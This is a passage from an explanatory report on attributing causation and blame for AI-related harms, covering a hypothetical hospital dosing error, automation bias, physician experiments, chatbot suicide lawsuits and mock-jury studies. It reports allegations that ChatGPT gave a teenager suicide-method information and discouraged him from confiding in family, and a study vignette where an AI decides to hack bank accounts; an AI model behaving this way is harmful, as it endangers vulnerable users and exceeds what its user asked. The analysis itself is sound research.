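Suppose, using invented numbers, that a heatwave has a probability of 1% today, 0.98% without one small producer, and one in a billion without any warming. Removing the producer from today's world lowers the probability by 0.02 percentage points, while adding it to an otherwise unwarmed world changes almost nothing. The average of these two effects is about 0.01 percentage points, which is 100,000 times the original one in a billion. By this measure, the producer has made the heatwave 100,000 times more likely, yet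 removing it would cut today's risk by only 2%.

The choice of measure makes a similar difference in the real results. Carbon Brief reported that Saudi Aramco's emissions made 51 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely, but made the 213 heatwaves only 0.04°C hotter on average. Climate change as a whole made them 1.7°C hotter, so the company's share by temperature is a little over 2%. The probability figures are also much less certain than the temperature figures because, as Scientific American notes, the most extreme heatwaves are rare.

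The estimates also depend on choices unrelated to climate models. Both studies attribute the emissions from burning fuel to the producer that sold it, although one could attribute the same emissions to the drivers and power stations that burned it. An AI model's provider and the company that deploys it could similarly dispute which of them is responsible for a harm. Callahan and Mankin estimate that a producer of 5% of all emissions caused $4.2 trillion of losses if the count starts in 1850, but $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, around the time scientists reached a consensus on climate change. They leave the choice of starting date to lawyers, judges and juries.

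### Whether to divide at all

Lewontin would say that no one should divide a harm among causes that interact. If one man lays bricks and another mixes the mortar, no measurement can show how much of the wall each built. The hospital case supports this view. The wrong dose's share of the harm ranges from 3% to 82%, and the data don't favour any figure in between, so a report that puts it at 33% presents a convention as a measurement.

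Shares are also easy to mistake for the fraction of injuries that a repair would prevent. Fixing the assistant would prevent 32 of the 39 injuries, or 82%, although its share of the harm is 33%. Removal effects are the right figures for deciding what to repair, and it doesn't matter that they total 240% of the harm.

Calculating Shapley shares requires all eight rows of the hospital's table, including combinations that may almost never occur, while calculating removal effects requires only four. With ten factors, the table would have 1,024 rows. An error in one row can change every share. If the harm rate with a skipped check, no limit and the right dose were 16 per 1,000 instead of 8, the wrong dose's share would fall from 33% to 26%.

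Gizmodo quoted Quilcaille as saying, "I cannot as a scientist assign legal responsibilities for these events." He said he could only show that each producer contributes. Karsten Haustein, a climate scientist who commented on the same study in Scientific American, went further: "We absolutely can allocate blame, and we absolutely should."

The best reply to Lewontin is practical. If an injured patient is owed money and three organisations contributed to the injury, somebody will decide how much each one pays, even if the investigator refuses to divide the harm. Her refusal only makes it more likely that people will use an unstated rule, such as charging whoever acted last. A stated rule can at least be criticised, and organisations can agree on one before they know whether it will favour them. For this reason, Aryan and colleagues want manufacturers and suppliers to put their rule into contracts.

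Lewontin's objection is also weaker where interactions are small. If removing each cause, adding each cause and the Shapley value all give similar shares, as they roughly would for the income losses from heat, the division is informative about the world. If the shares differ as much between rules as they do in the hospital case, they mostly reflect the choice of rule.

The hospital's investigator should therefore first report the removal effects, which are 32, 34 and 30 of the 39 excess harms, and add that 22 of the 39 needed all three factors. If the parties then ask for shares, she can give them as 33%, 37% and 30%, name the rule used to calculate them, and note that the assistant's share rises from 33% to 42% if the hospital counts as one party.

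## Human errors that the AI system helped to produce

The division of the hospital's harm counted the skipped check and the assistant as separate causes, but the clinician may have skipped the check because of the assistant. If so, some of the harm that people would attribute to human error is also an effect of the AI system.

### How a system makes errors more likely

People watch a system less closely when it usually works, which researchers call automation complacency. Automation bias is the related tendency to adopt a system's advice without verifying it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review that attributed both to how people divide their limited attention. The hospital's clinicians have good reasons to focus on other work. If the assistant is wrong once in 500 orders and a check takes 30 seconds, a clinician who checks everything spends more than four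 hours for each error she catches. The operator in the Tempe crash faced a similar temptation to watch less closely after dozens of drives on the same route.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that result from automation bias. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice even though she has information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the system didn't prompt her. Investigators can easily miss omissions because the logs contain no wrong recommendation.

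A system can also trigger so many unimportant warnings that people stop paying attention to them. If the pharmacy software shows 50 warnings a shift and only one matters, clinicians will learn to click past them all, and somebody may eventually switch the warnings off. If the assistant's odd suggestions set off most of those warnings, even the missing dose limit is partly an effect of the AI system.

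Persuasion is harder to assess. Language models produce fluent, confident-sounding text, so it is plausible that people accept their mistakes more readily than those of older software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

The investigator needs different records for each of these explanations. For complacency, she needs the assistant's track record before the incident. For alert overload, she needs the number of warnings and how many were false. For persuasion, she needs the exact words on the screen.

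### Total, direct and mediated effects

Three quantities separate what the assistant did by itself from what it did through the clinician:

- The **total effect** is the change in harm when the recommendation changes and the clinician responds as she naturally would.
- The **direct effect** is the change in harm when the recommendation changes but the clinician checks as often as she would have without that change.
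- The **mediated effect** is the rest of the total, which passes through the clinician's response.

Among the hospital's orders with the dose limit off, clinicians skip 10% of checks when the assistant words its recommendations plainly and 40% when it adds a confident line such as "dose verified for this patient". In the original table, a right dose harms 2 patients per 1,000 if the clinician checks it and 8 if she doesn't. A wrong dose harms 6 per 1,000 with a check and 40 without one.

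| Recommendation | Checks skipped | Calculation | Harmed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right dose, plain wording | 10% | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 | 2.6 |
| Right dose, confident wording | 40% | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 | 4.4 |
| Wrong dose, plain wording | 10% | 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 40 | 9.4 |
| Wrong dose, confident wording | 40% | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 40 | 19.6 |

A confidently worded wrong dose has a total effect of 19.6 − 2.6 = 17.0 extra injuries compared with a plainly worded correct dose. The direct effect is 9.4 − 2.6 = 6.8, and the remaining 10.2, or 60%, occurs through the clinician's skipped checks. An investigator who treated those skipped checks as purely human error would attribute only 6.8 of the 17.0 extra injuries to the assistant.

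The 60% figure depends on the order in which she makes the changes. If she starts with the right dose and changes only the wording, harm rises from 2.6 to 4.4, so the effect through the clinician appears to be 1.8, or 11%. The difference between 10.2 and 1.8 is 8.4 injuries that occur only with both the wrong dose and the extra skipped checks. In an incident where the dose was wrong, 10.2 is more useful because it is the number of injuries that plain wording would have prevented.

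Attributing skipped checks to the assistant also raises the probability of necessity (PN) for a single patient. Clinicians skip 40% of checks when a wrong dose is confidently worded, and would skip 10% without the confident wording. If confident wording never makes anyone more careful, the probability that a clinician who skipped a check would otherwise have done it is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. For a patient harmed on an order with all three factors, the earlier PN of 0.80 assumed that the clinician would have skipped the check regardless. If three-quarters of those clinicians would have checked, the comparison rate falls from 8 to 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.5 per 1,000, and PN rises to 0.91.

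The clinician is still one of the causes. If she had checked the dose, the risk would have fallen from 40 to 6 per 1,000, whatever her reason for skipping the check. The 10.2 injuries depend on both her and the assistant, so a report shouldn't subtract them from either one's total.

Mediated effects are harder to estimate than total effects. If clinicians skip more checks on busy wards, and busy wards also have sicker patients, skipped checks will look more dangerous than they are. Randomly assigning the recommendations wouldn't solve this, because clinicians would still decide which ones to check. But the hospital could ethically test part of the causal chain, the effect of wording on checking, by randomly varying the wording on orders where a pharmacist has already confirmed the dose. The test might exaggerate the effect for wrong doses, since some of those look strange enough to make a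 clinician stop and check.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In an incident, nobody knows what the clinician would have done without the AI system's advice. In some experiments, researchers come close to observing this by having people answer both before and after they see the advice.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment with 46 physicians and 736 pairs of answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with a language model's help. But when the model was wrong and the physician had initially been right, physicians switched to a wrong answer 8% of the time if they saw no supporting citation and 65% of the time if they saw one.

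Citations also raised physicians' acceptance of good advice from 34% to 77%. But the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer. Those who already found the answer convincing may have rated its source more generously, so the citations probably don't account for the whole difference.

In a 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants judged images before and after seeing an AI system's heatmap and its yes-or-no decision. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students. The students gained 4.4 points across all images but lost 3.4 on those that showed disease. An AI system can therefore improve accuracy on average while reducing it for one group of patients.

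*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to imitate how users come to trust a system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
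| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are much larger than those in the radiography experiment, partly because they compare wrong advice with right advice, so they include the benefit of the right advice as well as the damage from the wrong advice. They can't show how many errors the radiologists would have made with no advice.

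Other results suggest that such errors can be rare. In a randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations, or 0.6%. Only 12 met the strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. But these figures are out of all observations, including those where the AI was right. An accurate system will rarely mislead people, even if they believe everything it tells them. An investigator who knows that the advice was wrong needs the rate at which people accept wrong advice.

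The rate at which people accept incorrect AI recommendations varies greatly. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment mostly with nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although on average they trusted these less than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who mostly relied on their own judgement. The participants' answers in the first study suggest that interviews alone can't settle whether an AI system contributed to an error, because a clinician who says she never really trusted the assistant may still have followed it.

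These experiments all used simplified tasks, and none measured skipped checks on a real ward. People who have to commit to an answer before seeing bad advice may resist it better than those who see it from the start. The hospital's investigator could use the experiments to show that the effect is plausible, but she would have to estimate its size from the hospital's own orders.

### The Setzer and Raine cases

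When someone harms themselves after talking to a chatbot, their own act comes between the AI system and the harm. Families have sued chatbot companies over several suicides, and these lawsuits depend largely on whether the chatbot influenced that act.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, along with its two founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had taken his own life at 14, and she blamed his long and intimate conversations with the company's chatbots (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The defendants argued that the chatbot was a service whose output the constitution protects as free speech, but Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*). The parties later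 settled, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death. Character.AI announced that it was entering bankruptcy in October 2026.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the case as the first of its kind against OpenAI. The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods, helped him write a note and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also say that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards, and that its monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages without anyone intervening.

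OpenAI replied that a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT did not cause his death, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported. Its arguments bear on different questions:

| OpenAI's argument | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| Adam had serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT | The probability that he would have died anyway |
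| He also got information from a website and another AI platform | Whether ChatGPT's information made a difference, but not whether its alleged encouragement did |
| He said he had reached out to people who ignored him | Other contributing causes |
| ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times | A possible protective effect, to weigh against the alleged harmful ones |
| He broke the terms of use | Who should answer for the harm, and not what caused it |

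The third argument raises the same problem as the skipped check. Other people's failure to help is a separate contributing cause if it was unrelated to ChatGPT. But if ChatGPT persuaded Adam to hide how he felt, as his parents allege, it indirectly caused part of that failure. Both could be true at different times, and the dated messages may show which came first.

California is now handling the Raine case together with other lawsuits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). In July 2026, Swift reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that lawyers expected about two dozen lawsuits to grow to 50 or more and that the litigation could take years. By 1 December the group had 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families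 and OpenAI disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which affects how strict a legal standard OpenAI has to meet.

### Prior illness, base rates and self-selection

A replay could show how a different version of ChatGPT would have answered Adam's messages, but not how he would have responded to those answers.

Prior illness makes the comparison harder, but it doesn't necessarily favour the company, because it can make someone both more likely to die without the chatbot and more susceptible to it. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot raises a vulnerable person's risk of suicide from 1 to 3 in 1,000, and a healthy person's from 1 to 1.1 in 100,000. The fraction of attributable risk (FAR) is 0.67 for the vulnerable person and only 0.09 for the healthy one, even though the vulnerable person's risk was far higher to begin with.

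Specific traces in a person's life can help show whether a chatbot influenced them. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, and his father is among those suing OpenAI. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the father says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT. Mathias had written a sentence about "the flourishing mind" on the back of a painting. This is better evidence of influence than the number of hours he spent chatting, because it connects the content of the conversations to his own thinking. But according to the family's lawsuit, he had also been reading a book about Marcus Aurelius, a Stoic philosopher, which could have introduced him to the same ideas.

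OpenAI estimated in late 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations, which implies about 800 million weekly users. The worldwide suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, so a group of 800 million would have some 72,000 suicides a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. The users differ from the world's population in age and country, so the real figure could be quite different. The number of lawsuits therefore can't show that ChatGPT raises the suicide rate. A stable national rate can't show that it is harmless either, because a 1% increase among users would mean about 720 more deaths a year, spread over many countries.

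Comparing heavy users with other people doesn't solve the problem either, because people in distress may use chatbots more. The following invented population has a million people, and the chatbot has no effect on any of them:

| | Heavy users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People in severe distress (risk 200 per 100,000) | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Other people (risk 5 per 100,000) | 95,000 | 855,000 |
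| Suicides per 100,000 in the whole group | 39 | 12 |

Someone who saw only the last row would calculate a FAR of about 0.70 for a chatbot that caused none of the harm. Adjusting for distress would correct this error, but only if the researchers measured distress before the heavy use began, since heavy use may itself make some people more distressed.

Chatbot companies could produce better evidence than outsiders. They know when each user received an update, and they can test safeguards by giving them to randomly chosen users first. Suicides are too rare for most such tests, so researchers would have to measure something more common, such as whether a user who mentions suicidal thoughts then contacts a helpline. They would still need other evidence to show that this outcome predicts deaths.

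### Causality scales from drug safety

Drug-safety staff often have to judge whether a medicine harmed a patient who was already ill. Many use a ten-question questionnaire that Claudio Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981. Each question has a fixed number of points. A total of 9 or more means the drug was a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and 0 or less "doubtful".

Here is how the main questions would apply to a suicide after chatbot use by someone with earlier suicidal thoughts:

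| Question, adapted from drugs to chatbots | Points |
|---|---|
| Did the event come after the exposure? | +2 |
| Could something else have caused it alone? | −1 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 |
| Did it improve when the exposure stopped? | 0, unknown |
| Did it return when the exposure resumed? | 0, unknown |
| Did it get worse with more exposure? | 0, or +1 if the logs show this |

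The total is 2 or 3, which means "possible". A person with the same history who had only asked the chatbot for algebra help would also score at least 2. The scale barely distinguishes the two cases because it was made for substances, whose effects don't depend on the content of a conversation.

An adapted scale would need questions about content. Did the chatbot raise the subject or respond to it? Did it encourage the act or discourage contact with other people? Did the person do something specific that it had suggested? The questions about stopping and resuming could work for harms short of death, such as delusions or suicidal thoughts. Chat logs record exposure to the minute, so an investigator may be able to see whether someone's symptoms eased during a break from the chatbot and returned when they resumed using it. But the person might have taken the break because they were already feeling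 better.

Such a scale would help reviewers treat similar reports consistently and pick out cases for closer investigation. Its score wouldn't be a probability, and a rating of "possible" wouldn't be enough to settle a lawsuit. Developers would also need cases where the answer is already known to test the scale, and there are hardly any for chatbots and suicide.

### Deliberate misuse

Sometimes a person who uses an AI system causes harm on purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, saying that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. Courts have their own rules for deliberate acts that come between a defendant and a harm.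 For an investigator, the relevant question is how much the AI system added to what the person could already have done.

The comparison case is therefore the same person with a search engine, books, other software and the same amount of time. The AI may have added something even if the information was already public, because the person might not have found it, understood it or managed to put it into practice without the AI. A novice may gain a great deal from an answer that contains nothing new to an expert, so the investigator has to establish what this person already knew.

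Measuring only added capability can also miss the effect of encouragement. Suppose 1,000 people are tempted to commit a certain fraud. Without AI, 100 of them try it and 20 succeed. With a chatbot's instructions, 30 of those 100 succeed. If the chatbot also talks another 50 people into trying, and they succeed at the same rate, the total reaches 45. The full effect is 25 extra frauds, but a test of added capability would find only 10. Encouragement matters even more in the suicide cases, where OpenAI's point about other sources of information concerns only what Adam could have learned elsewhere.

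Researchers can measure how much an AI system adds to people's capability by randomly assigning them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the AI system, then giving both groups a harmless version of the task. They can't ethically measure how many people a chatbot would talk into a crime. In a real case, the person's earlier searches, failed attempts and messages may show whether the plan existed before the chatbot became involved.

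If an attacker used instructions from one chatbot, that chatbot was an actual cause of the attack, even if a competitor's chatbot would have given the same help. A company may argue otherwise, but that is like saying that Suzy's rock didn't break the bottle because Billy's would have. The competitor's chatbot could bring the added capability close to zero, and it suggests that fixing only one of the two chatbots would prevent little harm.

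## How people assign blame between humans and AI

Investigators, jurors and officials judge causes with much the same habits as everyone else. Psychologists have measured some of these habits by giving people short stories about AI incidents and changing one detail at a time.

### One bank hack, told several ways

Carro and Lagnado, in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a story about a man called Henry Brown, who asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly". He doesn't suggest anything illegal, but the system decides to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Fifty people rated how far Brown and the AI had each caused the losses, on a scale from 0 to 100. Other groups read different versions:

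| Story | Causality rating for the AI | Causality rating for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The human asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 80 | 42 |
| The AI decides both to seek money and to hack | 78 | 48 |
| The human tells the AI to hack | 62 | 82 |
| The AI asks for money, and the human decides to hack | 27 | 93 |
| The AI tells the human to hack | 56 | 84 |

When one party set a harmless goal and the other chose the crime, participants rated whoever chose the crime as the bigger cause. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, they rated the human as the bigger cause in either role. Carro and Lagnado attribute this to autonomy, because an AI system that follows an order looks like a tool, whereas a person given the same order could have refused.

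Some of the rise from 42 to 82 could also come from wording, because the version in which Brown orders the hack calls him "a malicious user". Ratings varied even between groups that read almost the same story. The first fifty people rated Brown at 42, and a second group rated him at 51.

Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party, which is close to the but-for test. When Brown ordered the hack, their estimates were nearly the same without him (24 out of 100) as without the AI (22). Yet they rated him much higher than the AI for causality (82 against 62) and blame (87 against 47). Their causality ratings must therefore reflect something besides whether each party made a difference, probably a judgement about who behaved worse.

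When the story included a developer who had skipped safety tests, people gave the developer a causality rating of about 82 and the AI 73, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the developer barely changed the AI's rating but significantly lowered Brown's.

In another version, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out. Brown's causality rating fell from 51 to 25, although he had done the same thing and the ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total. Describing the AI system in as much technical detail as possible might therefore help a lawyer defend a user.

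Removing a party can matter just as much. When Nguyen and colleagues ruled out fault for the AI itself, the user's or victim's share rose in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI. Much of this came from all the remaining shares growing in proportion to their original size, but in 27% of answers the user or victim gained more than that. One participant originally assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI removed, the victim's share rose to 25% and the company's fell to 30%.

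Carro and Lagnado recruited about 690 people online in Britain and the United States. Every version of their story was about the same bank hack and stated exactly who had decided what, which investigators often can't establish.

### When nobody knows who made the mistake

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people. In the story participants were given, a two-member team at a bank mishandles loan applications, for example by discriminating against some applicants, and nothing shows which member was at fault. Participants held a human more responsible when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another human. In one experiment, the gap was 14 points out of 100 for a serious harm and 11 for a filing error. People who imagined being the human in the team also rated themselves 7 to 10 points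 more responsible when their teammate was an AI system.

In the first bank-hack story, by contrast, people mostly blamed the AI, but they knew that it had chosen the crime. Without such information, people may assume that a human has more freedom to decide. Nyilasy and colleagues found that perceived autonomy helped explain their results, but beliefs about whether the AI had a mind did not. They did not register their analyses in advance, but the effect appeared in all four experiments.

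If the explanation is right, people will tend to blame the human when records are missing. Suppose the hospital's investigator can't establish whether the wrong weight came from the patient's record or from the assistant. Readers of the report may lean towards blaming the clinician, although the missing evidence is no reason to think the clinician was at fault.

Studies of cars disagree as well. Nguyen and colleagues contrast two experiments. In one, by Awad and colleagues (2020), people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers made mistakes. In the other, by Franklin and colleagues (2021), people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. The results may differ because the experiments made different comparisons. In a car with shared control, a human driver could have prevented the crash. When a machine drives alone, people can compare it only with a human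 who might have been driving instead.

People's stated views about AI don't predict their judgements very well either. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes a study in which people said an AI driving assistant was merely a tool but still held it partly responsible for what happened. They did not do the same for an ordinary navigation instrument.

Carro and Lagnado also cite a healthcare study in which people blamed humans and AI about equally, and a farming study in which they blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision. So an investigator can't correct for bias by always shifting blame in the same direction.

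### Doctors who follow or override AI

In mock-jury studies of doctors, participants answer a narrower question, whether the doctor took reasonable care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story in which an AI system recommends a treatment, the doctor accepts or rejects it, and the patient is harmed. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added German participants, including physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

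The patient, Ella, has ovarian cancer and gets either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision:

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
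| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

A doctor who rejects the unusual dose gives the standard one, so Ella gets the same treatment and suffers the same harm in the first and last rows. American adults still rated the doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended that treatment. The two rows in which she gets the unusual dose also differ by 0.42 points. These effects are modest on a seven-point scale and come from a single story. The researchers also told participants to assume that the treatment had harmed Ella, so the ratings don't measure how jurors decide causation.

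People can blame a human more for an error if the human rejected correct advice from an AI system. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people, in which a radiologist misses a bleed in a patient's brain. With no AI in the story, 56% of participants sided with the patient. The share was 50% if an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% if the AI had found it.

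That increase isn't necessarily a bias. A radiologist who dismisses a warning has more information than one who never got one, and may have been more careless. But the strength of the warning depends on how often the system raises false alarms. If only 5 of every 100 scans it flags show a bleed, a radiologist who overrides a flag will usually be right.

The same research group later varied when the radiologist read the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. AJMC (2026), a health-care news site, notes that nobody knows whether a second reading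 would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the bleed.

In all these experiments, doctors were judged no more harshly for agreeing with the AI than for disagreeing with it. If clinicians expect this, they have another reason to accept the assistant's advice without question. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, warns that patients then undergo unnecessary scans and tests. The same expectation could make wrong doses more dangerous at the hospital, because clinicians would be less willing to override the assistant.

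### Knowing how it turned out

People who judge an incident usually know how it ended. This can lead to hindsight bias, seeing the result as more foreseeable than it was, and outcome bias, judging a decision by its result.

Of every 1,000 patients given the hospital's worst orders, 40 come to harm. The clinicians who treated the other 960 took the same risk, but nobody is investigating them. Outcome bias would make the clinicians whose patients were harmed look more careless. In a 1988 experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, people rated a surgeon's decision to operate as worse when the patient died than when he recovered, although the surgeon knew the same things in both cases.

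In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the effect of hindsight with a story about a city deciding whether to pay for a precaution against floods. About three-quarters of the people who judged the decision in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Most people who knew that a flood had followed thought the city had been negligent.

Judgments about missed findings on scans are especially prone to hindsight bias. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote in the 1990s that once jurors have been shown an abnormality and can see it themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. Berlin's claim rests on experience rather than measurement, but it probably applies to AI logs too. After an incident, anyone can find the line where the patient's weight has no unit, because they know what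 to look for.

The mock-jury studies of doctors can't show how much knowledge of the outcome affected people's judgements, because the patient came to harm in every version.

### What investigators can do about it

Warning people about hindsight bias doesn't seem to be enough. Kamin and Rachlinski tested a procedure designed to counter it and found no significant effect. Investigators can still organise their work to reduce the influence of these biases, though there is little direct evidence of how well this works.

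An investigator can separate causation from blame by first writing down what would have happened if each person or system had acted differently (the but-for question), and then asking what each should have done. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave similar answers to the but-for question for two parties they blamed very differently, which suggests that people can distinguish the two questions. But every participant answered both, so the study doesn't show whether separating the questions makes the answers more accurate.

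Judging responsibility requires more than knowing who contributed to the outcome. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tells people who rate responsibility to also consider whether someone could have acted otherwise, what they knew or controlled, and what their role required. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practical guide, warns that organisations often assign responsibility to whoever approved an action or happened to be on call. It recommends asking whether that person had the authority, information, tools and time to stop the action, but acknowledges that this practice lacks strong evidence.

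Another precaution is to choose the comparison case before seeing the results, because knowing the results can change people's judgments. When Nguyen and colleagues showed mock jurors how their fault percentages would affect compensation, one juror lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to be paid, but gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised the company's fault from 10% to 51% after assuming a promise about data safety that the story never mentioned.

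Jurors rarely crossed a threshold, doing so in 10 of 258 answers when they knew it affected payment and in 3 of 131 when they didn't. But unlike a vendor's own investigator, they had no money at stake. If the investigator writes down the comparison in advance, she can still change it, but others will be able to see that she did.

The hospital could also ask a second team to work independently. Even trained analysts often disagree about the causes of the same accident, so a second analysis would show how far the findings depend on who did the work. But if both teams know that the patient was injured, they may share a hindsight bias, which would make their agreement misleading. The hospital could instead mix the harmful order with 20 similar orders that harmed nobody, hide the outcomes and ask the second team which doses a careful clinician would have questioned. If the team doesn't pick out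 the harmful one, the error was probably less obvious than it looks now.

Telling people how often an AI is wrong can change how they assign blame. In the radiology experiment that Brown University describes, half of participants sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed. That share fell to a third when participants learned how often the system wrongly clears a scan. The experiment does not show whether the new verdicts were better.

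### When a formula disagrees with people

Some formal measures of responsibility match ordinary judgement fairly well. Urbaniak and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment in which Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility predicted how people divided responsibility within groups better than competing models did. However, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg note in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* that few studies cover tasks in which a human and an AI system take a series of interdependent steps.

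A mismatch between a formula's result and people's judgments of blame is an error if the formula is supposed to predict what jurors will say. But people's opinions can't refute a formula that is supposed to show what a repair would prevent. For example, correcting the hospital's wrong doses would prevent just as many injuries even if every juror blamed the clinician.

People also consider factors that a causal formula deliberately leaves out. In *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues test a model in which responsibility depends partly on an action's causal role and partly on what the action reveals about the person's character. Someone who switched off the dose limit out of spite would seem more responsible than someone who did it by mistake, even though the patients would be in the same danger.

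A formula for responsibility can be most useful when it contradicts people's impressions. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compares such a formula with how much people using a decision aid actually contributed and how responsible they felt. Douer and Meyer conclude that someone working with a far more capable system will have little causal responsibility, even if their formal role is major. Readers of the bank stories, by contrast, held a human more responsible when that person's teammate was an AI. A hospital that relied on such impressions could overestimate how much protection a clinician's approval provides.

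Still, ordinary judgement is sometimes the better guide. Nearly everyone agrees that Suzy's rock broke the bottle, and philosophers rightly took this as a reason to improve on the but-for test. In *Responsibility for influencing others*, Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu (2026) also found in three experiments that people hold those who can influence others more responsible, especially those who know about their influence. A formula that ignored such influence, for example how the assistant's confident wording contributed to skipped checks, would leave out a real cause.

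An intuition deserves less weight if it changes with details that shouldn't matter. For example, Brown's rating halved because the story described the AI in two parts. But formulas can have the same weakness, since Shapley shares depend on whether the investigator counts factors or parties.

People who agree about who was more at fault may still disagree on percentages. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. When their answers counted more heavily against one party than another, they gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of cases, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. But when a participant gave identical answers about two parties, their shares were within 10 percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with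 27% at random. So if a formula attributes 33% of the harm to the hospital's assistant and a panel of jurors attributes 25%, the difference is weak evidence against the formula. If the panel ranks the assistant last and the formula ranks it first, the investigator should find out why.

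## From causal findings to legal liability

A judge or jury hearing the injured patient's claim has to decide whether the assistant's vendor or the hospital pays, and how much, even if the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. To decide, courts use rules about what counts as a cause, who has to prove it and who bears the loss if the proof falls short. These rules vary between countries and between US states, but they have a good deal in common.

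### Factual cause and legal cause

Courts first look for a factual cause, usually with the but-for test. They then decide whether it was also a legal cause (American lawyers often say "proximate cause"), meaning that it was connected closely enough to the harm to justify holding the defendant liable.

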